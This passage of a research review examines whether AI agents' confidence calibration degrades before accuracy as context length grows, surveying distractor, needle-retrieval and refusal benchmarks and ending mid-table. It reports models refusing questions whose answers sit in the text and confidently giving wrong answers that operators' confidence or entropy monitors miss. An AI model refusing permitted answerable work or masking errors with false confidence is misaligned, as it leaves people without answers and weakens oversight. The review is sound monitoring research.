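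Calibration can fail without making confidence useless. The method of Garg and colleagues, average thresholded confidence, doesn't need the percentages to be right. It needs only a threshold fitted to graded answers, and takes the share of new answers above it as the accuracy. Suppose the billing agent has given ten answers in short contexts, eight of them right, and ten more in long contexts that nobody has graded:

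| Context | Confidence in each answer (%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Short, 8 of 10 right | 98, 96, 95, 93, 91, 88, 84, 79, 72, 60 | 85.6 |
| Long, ungraded | 97, 94, 92, 90, 85, 78, 74, 70, 66, 58 | 80.4 |

The error rate in short contexts is 20%, so two of the ten short-context answers must fall below the threshold. Any threshold between 72 and 79 meets this condition, such as 75. Four of the long-context answers fall below 75, so the method estimates 60% accuracy. Using mean confidence as the estimate would give 80%. Subtracting the 5-point drop in mean confidence from the short-context accuracy of 80% would give 75%.

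Garg and colleagues compared estimates of accuracy on shifted data with the true accuracy. When the estimate is a model's mean confidence, its error is the amount by which the model is overconfident, so their results also show how poorly calibrated the models were. The table gives the average error in percentage points, after temperature scaling on unshifted data.

| Shift | Mean confidence | Average thresholded confidence |
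|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Corrupted photographs | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Photographs of subtypes absent from training | 26.3 | 14.3 |

On the corrupted photographs, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 8.5 points, but the threshold method still estimated accuracy to within 2.5 points. An operator could therefore track an agent's accuracy after its calibration had failed, as long as more answers fell below the threshold when accuracy dropped. On unfamiliar subtypes, where errors are largest, the method's estimate was off by 14 points.

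Every such method relies on an assumption about the shift, and two plausible assumptions can conflict. For example, an agent may begin to see many more records that look like closed accounts. One possible explanation is that these records have become more common but are each as likely to be closed as before. Another is that more accounts really are closed, and closed accounts look the same as they always did. The agent's error rate can differ between the two cases even though the records are identical, so no method can be right about both.

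If the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same, an operator can estimate accuracy on new inputs by giving more weight to the graded cases that resemble them. This works only if the new inputs fall within the range of the graded ones. If every graded case has 4,000 tokens, none resembles a case with 140,000, so reweighting cannot estimate accuracy at that length even under this favourable assumption.

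### What harder questions do to confidence

Length may matter mainly because it makes a task harder. The effect of difficulty is easier to study, since researchers can vary difficulty while keeping the length of the text the same. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

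The gap between confidence and accuracy depended strongly on the test. On logic puzzles from the law school admission test, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with 86% confidence. On reading passages from the SAT, a college admission test, it was right 93% of the time with 79% confidence. Such tests differ in subject matter as well as difficulty, and Michael and colleagues made the comparison after seeing the data, so they also built a test in which only the difficulty changes. A model guesses the age at which an American of a given sex who has reached a given age will die, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supply the true probability.

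| Margin | Mean confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Confidence changed in the same direction as accuracy, but by too little. A noisy signal of accuracy will behave this way, because difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence.

The study also measures how fast each model's overconfidence gap grows as the best achievable accuracy falls. For each point of decline, the gap grew by an average of 0.73 points in ordinary chat models and 0.17 points in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The models scored close to the best achievable accuracy, so these rates allow a rough prediction for long contexts. If length makes a task harder and accuracy falls by 10 points, confidence should fall by about 3 points in a chat model and 8 in a reasoning model, widening their gaps by about 7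 and 2 points.

If length acts only by making tasks harder, the hypothesis that calibration fails before accuracy is false. With a 5-point threshold for every measure, accuracy would cross the threshold first. The gap between confidence and accuracy would cross it only after accuracy had fallen by about 7 points in a chat model and 30 in a reasoning model. A model that starts out underconfident, as most did on the reading passages, would at first become better calibrated.

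Context length may affect calibration differently, however. In the lifespan test, the difficulty is visible in the question, because a one-year margin is obviously narrow. An agent that has overlooked a line about account numbers 100,000 tokens earlier may have no such sign that its task has become harder. Michael and colleagues warn that adding or removing context may not reflect a question's true difficulty. Some models had also probably seen the life tables in training, which weakens the lifespan test, but the pattern held when the researchers kept only the answers with no evidence of this.

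### Removing the context by degrees

If a model loses access to part of a long context, the effect may resemble deleting that part. van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, deleted it deliberately. He took 400 questions about short encyclopedia passages and gave GPT-4o mini the full passage, only its opening part, or nothing, in five levels. At each level he asked every question ten times and computed two signals from the answers. With *p*ₖ as the share of samples that give answer *k*, they are

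$$c = \max_k p_k, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The sampled confidence *c* is the share of the most common answer. The entropy *H* measures how widely the samples spread over all answers, and is zero when all ten agree. With only two different answers, one signal determines the other, but with more they can separate:

| Ten samples | Confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for one answer, 5 for another | 0.5 | 0.69 |
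| 5 for one answer, 1 each for five others | 0.5 | 1.50 |

In both cases half the samples agree, so confidence is the same. Entropy more than doubles because the other half has scattered.

As the passage shrank, accuracy fell much faster than confidence did. The difference was greatest in a subset of 148 questions that depended on the passage, where accuracy dropped to 0.05 while confidence remained at 0.52. Entropy rose roughly in step with the drop in accuracy.

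In the subset, confidence fell by almost half from 1.0, which an operator could hardly miss. It started at 1.0 because van Buuren included a question only if entropy with the full passage was at most 0.05, which with ten samples requires all ten to agree. He also required an entropy of at least 0.5 without the passage, so the rise in entropy is partly a result of how he selected the questions, as he acknowledges. Over all 400 questions, with half the passage left, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy and confidence explained 19%, so neither signal predicted accuracy well.

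Neither signal changed before accuracy in this experiment, because entropy changed along with accuracy and confidence lagged behind accuracy. Entropy is also not a probability, so an operator needs graded answers to learn what an entropy of 1.5 implies about accuracy, and that relation may also change in long contexts. This experiment deleted a passage, whereas experiments that add distractors test whether entropy still responds when the answer remains in the text but is buried.

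For 41 of the 400 questions, both confidence and entropy failed completely as signals. For example, when asked what "AFC" stands for in a passage about American football, the model answered "American Football Conference" every time. Without the passage, it answered "Asian Football Confederation" with full confidence and zero entropy. Missing information does not always lower a model's confidence, because the model may have another answer available.

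False information in the context can also make models confidently wrong. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) rewrote supporting passages to contain plausible errors and gave them to three open-weight models. The models then gave wrong answers to many questions they had answered correctly without a passage, while their token-level uncertainty stayed low. The study varied the passages' content rather than their length, but the result may apply to long agent contexts, which often contain the agent's own earlier mistakes.

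### Confident errors on long sequences

A mathematical argument links confident errors to length itself. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) consider a model that must copy a string of zeros and ones. They prove that if the model correctly and confidently copies at least one string of every length, then beyond some length there is always another string of the same length that it copies wrongly, with almost no effect on perplexity.

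The proof rests on a continuity theorem by Pasten and colleagues (2025) for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For two inputs of equal length with the same last symbol, the theorem guarantees nearly identical output probabilities if the inputs differ in a small enough fraction of positions. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take a long string that the model copies confidently, and flip one bit.
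2. In a string of *N* bits, this changes a fraction 1/*N* of the positions. For large enough *N*, the fraction is small enough for the theorem to apply.
3. The model's output probabilities hardly change, so it writes out the original string. That copy is wrong in one place.
4. Perplexity averages over all *N* bits, so the effect of a single wrong bit shrinks toward zero as *N* grows.

Suppose the model copies a string of bits with one error, giving 99.9% probability to every bit it writes. At the error, the correct bit therefore gets only 0.1%. The perplexity of the correct copy is about 2.0 for a 10-bit string, well above the ideal value of 1, but only 1.008 for a 1,000-bit string. An operator without the correct copy can compute perplexity only for the model's own output, where every bit has 99.9% probability, so they would see even less sign of the error.

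Account numbers in an agent's context pose a similar risk, but the proof makes several assumptions. The model's position embeddings (the numbers that encode each token's place) must be of a kind the theorem covers, as most common ones are. The model must also always choose the most probable token, never let its probabilities reach zero, and copy the original string confidently at every length. The proof establishes that a wrongly copied string exists, but not at what length such errors begin in a real model or how common they are. It also doesn't establish that calibration degrades before accuracy, because the model's confidence on the altered string becomes unreliable at the same length at which it starts to copy that string wrongly.

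Veličković and colleagues tested for the effect in a small transformer and in Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight language model. They compared a string of 0s with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew, the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed, while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes tried to stop early.

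In another experiment, they trained a transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, using strings of up to 16 bits, and saved copies of it throughout training. On new strings of the lengths used in training, copies with lower perplexity were nearly always more accurate (the correlation between log-perplexity and the accuracy score was −0.94). On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, meaning that copies with lower perplexity tended to be less accurate. The most accurate copy on these strings was among the worst by perplexity. It was also among the most confident, and perplexity penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An operator choosing between two models by their perplexity on long inputs could therefore pick the less accurate one.

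## Experiments that lengthen the input and measure confidence

Researchers have run many experiments that keep a question and its evidence the same and add text around them. Most measured only accuracy, and no published study appears to plot ECE or AUROC against input length. There is good evidence on why accuracy falls, and a handful of experiments measured confidence with and without extra text.

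### Three causes of falling accuracy

Adding text to a context makes the input longer, but it can also move the evidence relative to the start and the end and add statements that compete with the evidence.

The position of the evidence is the easiest cause to isolate. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked five open-weight models whether claims were true and placed the evidence inside an encyclopedia article about llamas. They tested 11 positions and four context lengths, from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results on one set of claims, half of them true.

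| Position of the evidence | Lowest accuracy at any length | Highest accuracy at any length |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 69% (2,000 tokens) | 75% (4,000 tokens) |
| Middle | 52% (16,000 tokens) | 63% (2,000 tokens) |
| End | 67% (8,000 tokens) | 76% (4,000 tokens) |

With the evidence at the start, the model did worst in the shortest context, so length did no visible harm. With the evidence in the middle of the longest context, it scored 52%, close to guessing and below the 62% it scored with no evidence. Two Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. They still count as having an early onset under the definition used here.

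For competing statements, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, offer a mathematical account. A transformer gives each part of the context an attention score, which determines how much that part influences the next token. Suppose each distractor has a small, independent chance of scoring high enough to draw attention away from the evidence, and let *q* be the chance that it does not. With *N* distractors, accuracy is then at most

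$$A_N \le a_0 + (1 - a_0)\,q^N$$

where *a*₀ is the accuracy the model can reach when the evidence gets too little attention. If *q* is 0.99 and *a*₀ is zero, the limit is 90% with 10 distractors, 37% with 100 and below 1% with 500. A single high-scoring distractor is enough to cause an error, and a larger collection is more likely to contain one.

However, *N* counts only text that could plausibly compete with the evidence, so an article about llamas adds thousands of tokens but hardly any competitors. The proof also assumes that distractor scores are independent and normally distributed. Neither assumption held exactly when Ghaffari and colleagues measured attention in two small models.

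They also varied the distractors while keeping the context at about 20,000 tokens. When the other 299 records were about unrelated objects, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 answered every question correctly. When those records had the same format as the correct record but described other characters, Claude's accuracy fell to 89% and GPT-4.1's to 97%. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, and it is based on 36 answers because many calls to the model failed.

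Length is the hardest cause to separate from the others. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, kept a passage of up to 256 tokens that contained the answer and put passages from other questions in front of it. On questions about a single passage, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 63.5% at 256 tokens to 57% at 2,048. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents, it fell from 57.5% to 30.5%.

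Ghaffari and colleagues tested the same model on questions from the same collection and got a very different curve. Accuracy stayed between 65% and 68% from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, then fell to 59% at 128,000 and 57% at 512,000.

The way the researchers built the contexts may explain the difference. Dhara and Sheth's passage only had to contain the answer, so it may have lacked another fact that the question depended on. A model can often still pick out the answer when there is little other text, but not when there is seven times as much. Ghaffari and colleagues included all the supporting passages, and their shortest context already had about 27 distractors, so an early drop may have happened before their first measurement. Given these two results, a single "safe length" for GPT-4.1 would make little sense.

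Neither experiment removes competition completely. Du and colleagues (2025), cited in *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026), got a cleaner result. They found that longer contexts can reduce accuracy even when a model can attend only to the relevant tokens, so length seems to do some harm by itself. In ordinary documents, all three causes act together. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that all 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens were less accurate at 128,000.

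### Chroma's study of 18 models

In *Context Rot* (2025), Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. The main task was to find one sentence, the "needle", in a long collection of essays or research papers. For example, one question asks for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the answer in the needle is to write every week. The researchers kept the question and needle the same but tested eight lengths of surrounding text and 11 positions for the needle. In other tasks, models answered questions about long chat histories and copied sequences of repeated words.

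Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the needle's wording was less similar to the question's. The better models answered even these harder questions well in short inputs, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. The needle's position made no notable difference, unlike in the fact-checking experiment.

Chroma then added distractors, such as sentences about advice from a college professor or the classmate's worst advice. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Some lowered it much more than others, and these differences widened as the input grew. A distractor that a model handles easily at 1,000 tokens may therefore cause errors at 100,000.

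Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to abstain when uncertain and state that they could find no answer. GPT models gave wrong answers most often, and many of these sounded confident. An operator would notice if the billing agent stopped to report that it couldn't find the rule about closed accounts, but not if it confidently applied the wrong rule.

Claude's abstentions are not evidence of an early warning that accuracy is about to fall. The needle was always in the text, so every abstention was unwarranted and counted against accuracy at the same length. Chroma compared the models' answers, not their stated probabilities, so "confident" describes only how the GPT answers read.

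Newer models have replaced those that Chroma tested, but it is unclear which of its results still apply, because later studies used other tasks. Its general finding, that models do worse on longer inputs, still holds for some newer models. Rodionov and colleagues placed Shakespeare's plays before graduate-level science questions and tested five models released after Chroma's report. Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.6% with and without the plays, while gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. The contrast between Claude and GPT models may also have changed, since it depends on how each company trains its models to handle uncertainty.

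### One decoy among fifty distractors

An experiment by Ghaffari and colleagues shows that token count can be a poor predictor of risk. They hid a sentence stating a secret code among 50 other sentences and asked Gemma 3 4B for the code. They then replaced some of the filler sentences with decoys that had the same wording as the true sentence but a different number, so the length of the context hardly changed.

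| Decoys among the 50 sentences | Accuracy | Accuracy expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

A single decoy cut accuracy by a third, but the model still answered every question correctly when the researchers surrounded the true sentence with 400 filler sentences (about 5,400 tokens).

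The last column, which is not in the study, suggests that the model was guessing. If a decoy differs from the true sentence only in its number, nothing in the text identifies the right code, and even a perfect reader would have to guess. With *k* decoys, a guess is right with probability 1/(*k* + 1). The measured accuracies fit this well, given that each rests on only 15 trials. The experiment may therefore show how the model responds when a question has no clear answer, rather than a failure to find the right answer.

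Agents encounter such questions in practice. The billing agent may have read an old and a new version of the note about closed accounts, with nothing to show which is current. If it reads the second version at step 40, the risk jumps then, whether the context holds 5,000 tokens or 100,000. An alarm based on token count would miss this. Counting contradictory records would be a better measure, but it requires a way to recognize contradictions.

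The same design would make a good test of calibration, because the right confidence is known in advance. With one decoy, it is 50%. Ghaffari and colleagues did not measure confidence. They noticed that some wrong answers contained several codes or a comment about confidence, but they didn't count these cases.

In a related test, the surrounding story did indicate which value was correct. GPT-4o answered all ten questions correctly with 100 surrounding sentences, and eight of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. Every wrong answer was again a decoy from the text rather than an invented value. Ten trials per length are too few to show at what length errors begin.

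### Irrelevant text can raise stated confidence

The strongest evidence for the hypothesis comes from Rodionov and colleagues, who changed the context of a piece of reasoning without changing the reasoning. The model was Qwen3-32B and the questions were from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The experiment had three steps:

1. The model solved the problems, either alone or after a long stretch of Shakespeare.
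2. The researchers cut the last 64 tokens from each piece of reasoning.
3. They placed the same reasoning after different amounts of irrelevant text and asked the model how confident it was.

The table gives the share of solutions that received the highest possible confidence score.

| Where the model wrote the reasoning | Rated with no extra text | Rated after 128 irrelevant tokens | Rated after 16,000 irrelevant tokens |
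|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% |
| After a long irrelevant text | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% |

The reasoning in each row is identical, so its quality can't explain the rise in confidence. Shakespeare's plays contain no evidence about a mathematics problem, yet the model became much more confident. The hypothesis requires this kind of change, where confidence changes for a reason unrelated to whether the work is right.

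The rise in Qwen3-32B's top confidence scores, from 62% to 90% of solutions, does not yet establish that its calibration got worse. The share of top scores is not the same as mean confidence, and the model may have been underconfident to begin with. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a smaller model, solved 95.2% of the MATH-500 problems when they were presented alone and 93.2% when they followed irrelevant text. If Qwen3-32B was similarly accurate, the higher share of top scores may match its accuracy better. On harder problems, the same rise in confidence could make the model badly overconfident.

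The models also behaved as if they were more confident. When Qwen3-32B continued nearly finished reasoning, it stopped within 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the input had no extra text and in 46% when 16,000 irrelevant tokens came first. With the extra tokens, it also wrote words such as "wait" and "maybe" less often. The effect on complete answers was large in most models, as the results on the science questions show.

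| Model | Change in accuracy after irrelevant text | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 points | −16% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.5 points | −44% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −3.0 points | −44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −3.6 points | −31% |
| gpt-oss-120b | −20.7 points | −66% |

Shorter reasoning looks like a promising warning sign because an operator can count reasoning tokens without knowing the right answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened the reasoning on mathematics problems by 18%. But an agent's reasoning also gets shorter when its next task is easier.

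Training can largely prevent this shortening of the reasoning without preventing the loss of accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained a version of Olmo-3-7B on examples with irrelevant text added. Before this training, 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation shortened the model's reasoning by 40% and lowered its accuracy by 5.4 points. Afterwards, the same amount shortened the reasoning by only 9%, but accuracy still fell by 6.3 points.

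Removing the irrelevant text helped somewhat more than asking the model to check its work. Gemma 4 31B solved 67.0% of a set of olympiad problems after a long irrelevant text. When told to check everything again, it solved 68.3% with the text still in place and 71.8% with the text removed.

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise in stated confidence with much shorter inputs. They gave models one passage that contained the answer, then added two passages of a single kind. The table shows the results for two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

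| Added passages | Mean stated confidence | Fall in AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | Fall in AUROC, DeepSeek version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the question | Rose | 8.6% | 15.7% |
| Related, but without the answer | Rose | 4.6% | 10.7% |
| Supporting a wrong answer | Stayed about the same | 9.1% | 16.1% |

Unrelated passages thus made the models more confident and their confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. ECE rose in all three cases, most with passages that supported a wrong answer. The charts for this comparison don't include accuracy, so they can't show whether calibration worsened while accuracy stayed flat. They do suggest that distracting text can distort confidence even without a long context, since this comparison used only three short passages.

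These results differ from van Buuren's, in which deleting parts of a passage lowered confidence. Overlooking a fact in a crowded context may not affect a model's confidence in the same way as having the fact removed.

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and its correctness fixed and changed only the context in which they read the probability of its tokens. Across five open models and four sets of questions, this shifted the difference in ECE between token probabilities and stated confidence by 0.287 on average, and the difference in AUROC by 0.189. A study that compares token probabilities at 4,000 and 64,000 tokens must therefore read them the same way at both lengths, or it may report a calibration failure caused by the measurement.

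### Entropy as hard distractors accumulate

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added up to ten hard distractors to the input, which resemble the question but don't help answer it. They measured uncertainty as entropy, calculated from the model's token probabilities instead of from repeated samples. Entropy rose steadily as they added distractors, so it does increase when the answer stays available but the text around it gets more confusing.

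The study does not pair this curve with an accuracy curve over the same range. Its main accuracy results compare questions without distractors to questions with one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average accuracy over 11 tests fell from 80% to 57% with a single hard distractor. On MultihopRAG, which requires combining several documents, its accuracy fell from 84% to 33%.

These results give little reason to think that entropy rises before accuracy falls. If one distractor already causes a large drop in accuracy, there is no period in which entropy could rise while accuracy stays flat. Entropy also rose steadily, so most of its increase came after the first distractor. Accuracy fell less on some tests, though. On SealQA, a question-answering test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.6% without distractors and 64.0% with one. Measuring entropy and accuracy together on such a test, adding one distractor at a time,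 could show whether entropy rises first.

Another problem is that Lee and colleagues based their entropy score on the ten most uncertain tokens in each answer. A longer answer has more tokens, so its ten highest values tend to be larger even if the model is no less certain at a typical step. The models reasoned for longer when distractors resembled the question more closely, so longer answers may account for part of the rise in entropy.

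This also makes reasoning length harder to use as a warning. Models reasoned less when given Shakespeare and more when given distractors that resembled the question, but accuracy fell in both cases. An operator would have to watch for changes in either direction.

### The closest thing to a calibration curve

The closest published result to a curve of calibration against context length tracks calibration over the model's own output. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) divides long answers into small pieces whose correct content is known in advance, then measures ECE from the beginning of the answer to the end. With average token probability as the confidence signal, ECE rose steadily from about 0.2 to above 0.5. After a recalibration that grouped answers by confidence, ECE instead started high, dropped quickly and stayed much lower.

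The curve can't show which failure comes first, because a fall in accuracy with constant confidence could produce the same rise in ECE. It also can't show how many tokens into the answer the rise begins, because the horizontal axis is relative position in the answer. The model wrote the added text itself, so earlier mistakes may cause later ones.

There is even less evidence on how discrimination changes with length. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes an uncertainty measure based on a model's internal features. For Mistral-7B, the measure was worse at identifying wrong answers on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories, than on two question sets with shorter texts. The paper attributes this to the model's 32,000-token window, which 13.3% of the NarrativeQA examples exceed. But the three sets also differ in subject and difficulty, so the comparison does not isolate length.

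The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Bernardelle and colleagues tested the same claims at four lengths and 11 positions, with up to 4,000 claims in a set. If they had also asked for a confidence percentage with every verdict, they could have plotted curves for accuracy, ECE and AUROC from the same answers.

### Uncertainty as a trigger for reading more

UT-ACA, a system by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UT-ACA*, uses an uncertainty signal while a model works on a long input. Instead of attending to the whole input at every step, the model attends to a small part and gets more when a detector finds signs of trouble. For each token, the system does the following:

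1. It retrieves a few relevant blocks of the input, each 16 tokens long in the main tests, and the model writes a tentative token.
2. A small neural network examines the model's internal state and the logit margin, which is the difference between the two highest logits. It also carries information forward from earlier tokens, because one mistake can lead to others.
3. The network estimates the probability that the token belongs to a correct answer (*p*₍cor₎), to a statement that the information is missing (*p*₍unk₎), or to an unsupported claim (*p*₍hal₎).
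4. If *p*₍unk₎ or *p*₍hal₎ is greater than *p*₍cor₎, the system deletes the token, retrieves more blocks and has the model write it again.

Llama-3.1-8B reached 74.6% accuracy on 100 biographies of 171,000 to 400,000 tokens while attending to an average of 498 tokens of the input at a time, and 72.3% with a fixed budget of 512 tokens. The difference is about two biographies, and the researchers do not claim it is statistically significant.

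A threshold on the logit margin classified tokens as certain or uncertain with 55.5% accuracy, close to the 50% expected by chance. The margin does poorly partly because a model that lacks the answer can write "the text does not mention this" with high token probabilities. The full detector reached 83.4%, and a version without the logit margin or the memory of earlier tokens still reached 79.0%. Most of the useful information was therefore in the model's internal state, which people using a model through a company's service usually can't see.

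The detector caught 90% of uncertain tokens but also flagged 19% of the good ones. If 5% of all tokens were uncertain, only about one in five flagged tokens would be uncertain. False alarms add little time in UT-ACA, whose most accurate setting took about 103 seconds per biography compared with 100 for the fixed budget. They would matter much more if each one interrupted a person.

UT-ACA also solves a somewhat different problem from the billing agent's. The researchers trained the detector to recognize missing evidence by restricting what the model could read, whereas the billing agent has the note about closed accounts in its context and overlooks it. It is an open question whether the model's internal state looks the same when evidence is overlooked as when it is missing. In addition, a single accuracy figure for all tokens can't show whether the detector gets worse as the input grows.

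## Experiments in which the right response is to decline

A model may fail to find an answer in a long text because the text doesn't contain one or because the model overlooked it. Testing whether the model can tell these cases apart requires some questions that the text doesn't answer, because if every question has an answer in the text, trying to answer is always the right response. For example, an operator might ask a billing agent which rule covers customer numbers beginning with 8 when no file mentions such a rule. To decline correctly, the agent needs more than skill at finding text, because it also has to judge that it would have found the rule if there were one.

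A question with a false premise mixes the two. If the operator asks whether numbers beginning with 5 belong to closed accounts, when the note gives 7, the agent has to find the note and trust it over the question. The best response is to correct the premise. Declining is a mistake, because the answer is in the text, but it is safer than agreeing.

Results on unanswerable questions mean little by themselves, since a model that declines everything gets them all right. A better measure compares how often the model answers each kind of question:

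$$J = \Pr(\text{answers} \mid \text{answer in the text}) - \Pr(\text{answers} \mid \text{no answer in the text})$$

*J* is 1 if the model answers every answerable question and no unanswerable ones, and 0 if it is equally likely to answer both kinds. Suppose a model answers 95% of the answerable questions and 15% of the unanswerable ones in a short context, so *J* is 0.80. If those shares drop to 85% and 5% in a long context, the model has become more cautious, but *J* is still 0.80. If they change to 85% and 25%, *J* falls to 0.60, and the model has become worse at telling whether the text contains an answer.

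### Recall and refusals in VeyraBench

The widest comparison of recall and refusal across context lengths comes from VeyraBench, which Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, published in July. The text is a catalogue of 8,780 invented solar systems, guilds and creatures. A program generated it from syllables and random tables, so no model can know the facts from training. Eliav tested five models at up to six lengths, from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, and wrote the same facts in four formats: markdown, plain lines, prose and tables. At each length, the models answered 20 questions of each of these kinds:

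- recall questions, such as the name of the star in the Flasb system;
- false-premise questions, such as whether Flasb's star is 500 thousand kilometres wide, when the text gives 412;
- questions about a fact that the text never states for the entity in question.

Each model answered every question three times in each format, giving 240 answers for each kind of question at each length. Up to 64,000 tokens, recall was between 98 and 100% for every model and format. The table shows how often the models refused to answer the false-premise questions, with recall at longer lengths in the last column (averages over the four formats).

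| Model | 2,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 | Recall beyond 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% | 70% | 90% | – | – | 73% at 128,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 6% | 32% | 22% | 58% | 79% | 93% at 256,000, 75% at 512,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% | 25% | 93% at 256,000, 96% at 512,000 |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 0% | 13% | 36% | – | – | not tabulated |
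| Qwen 35B | 4% | 10% | 9% | 15% | – | – | not tabulated |

Claude Haiku fits the hypothesis best. Its refusals rose from 14% at 16,000 tokens to 70% at 64,000, while its recall stayed at 98% or more and fell only at 128,000. If onset is defined as a 10-point change, the onset for refusals lies between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens and the onset for recall between 64,000 and 128,000. Refusals therefore changed 48,000 to 126,000 tokens before recall did, or roughly 45 to 115 steps at 1,100 tokens a step.

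The evidence from the other models is weaker. Sonnet 5's refusals rose at 64,000 tokens, fell back at 128,000, and reached 58% at 256,000, when its recall had not yet fallen by 10 points. Qwen 27B's refusals also began to rise while its recall was intact. Gemini's refusals jumped at 256,000 tokens, the same length at which its recall dipped, and neither got worse at 512,000. Qwen 35B's refusals rose by only about 12 points in all.

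Haiku's refusals appear to rise before its accuracy falls only when refusals on false-premise questions are compared with errors on recall questions, which may be easier. On the false-premise questions, every refusal is an error, so accuracy fell at the same length as refusals rose. At 64,000 tokens, Haiku can have corrected at most 30% of the false claims.

The refusals might even reflect good judgement, since declining to confirm a figure was the right choice if Haiku could no longer find the width of Flasb's star. If it could still find the width, it was underconfident, and its calibration did fail before its recall. The recall and false-premise questions are separate sets, so we can't tell from the results which explanation is correct. An experimenter could find out by asking for each fact directly and then, in a fresh session, asking whether a wrong value for the same fact is right.

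By 512,000 tokens, much of Sonnet 5's apparent loss of recall was also due to refusals. With the catalogue in markdown, it failed a third of the recall questions. Three quarters of those failures were refusals citing insufficient information, and only about 8% of all its responses were wrong answers.

On the questions about missing facts, no model invented an answer in any of 5,760 attempts. This is impressive at 2,000 tokens, where Haiku also answered nearly every recall question and refused none of the false-premise questions, so its *J* was close to 1. At 128,000 tokens, the lack of invented answers is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because Haiku also refused 90% of the false-premise questions.

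The 240 answers in each cell come from only 20 questions, so they are far from independent. Haiku's jump from 14% to 70% is still too large to be noise. Even if each question counted only once, a difference between 3 refusals out of 20 and 14 out of 20 would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times. Sonnet's drop from 15% to 6% may well be noise. Perfect recall on 20 questions is also compatible with a true accuracy as low as 83%, so recall could have begun to fall by 64,000 tokens without showing in the results.

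The questions also differ from one length to the next. To check whether this mattered, Eliav repeated a fixed set of 20 questions from the shortest text at every longer length, and reports that refusals rise on these questions too, but the paper doesn't tabulate the results. The number of calls to each model implies that 20 is the total across all kinds of question, or about seven of each kind if they are evenly divided. Because each longer text begins with the shorter ones, the fixed questions concern only the first 2,000 tokens.

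Haiku's recall at 128,000 tokens averaged 73%, but it was 38% with plain lines and 82 to 87% with the other formats, even though the plain version is the shortest, at about 94,000 tokens. An agent's recall may therefore fall earlier or later depending on how its tools format their output. The study has a single author, but its code and raw answers are public.

### Grounding and fabrication in RIKER

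RIKER, a benchmark built from invented business documents, produced nearly the opposite result. To make it, Roig (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, filled a database with facts about leases, sales visits and employees, then generated documents from the database. A program can therefore score every answer. Roig reports three separate scores:

- grounding is accuracy on questions about a single document, such as the monthly rent in one lease;
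- aggregation is accuracy on questions that combine documents, such as how many leases a landlord has;
- fabrication is the error rate on trap questions, which ask about a person or company that appears nowhere, or about a clause that a particular lease lacks.

In March 2026, Roig published a larger study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, which ran 35 open-weight models on 172 billion tokens of such tests. Two successive versions of the model GLM behaved very differently:

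| Model | Score | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.6 | Fabrication | 7% | 14% | 72% |
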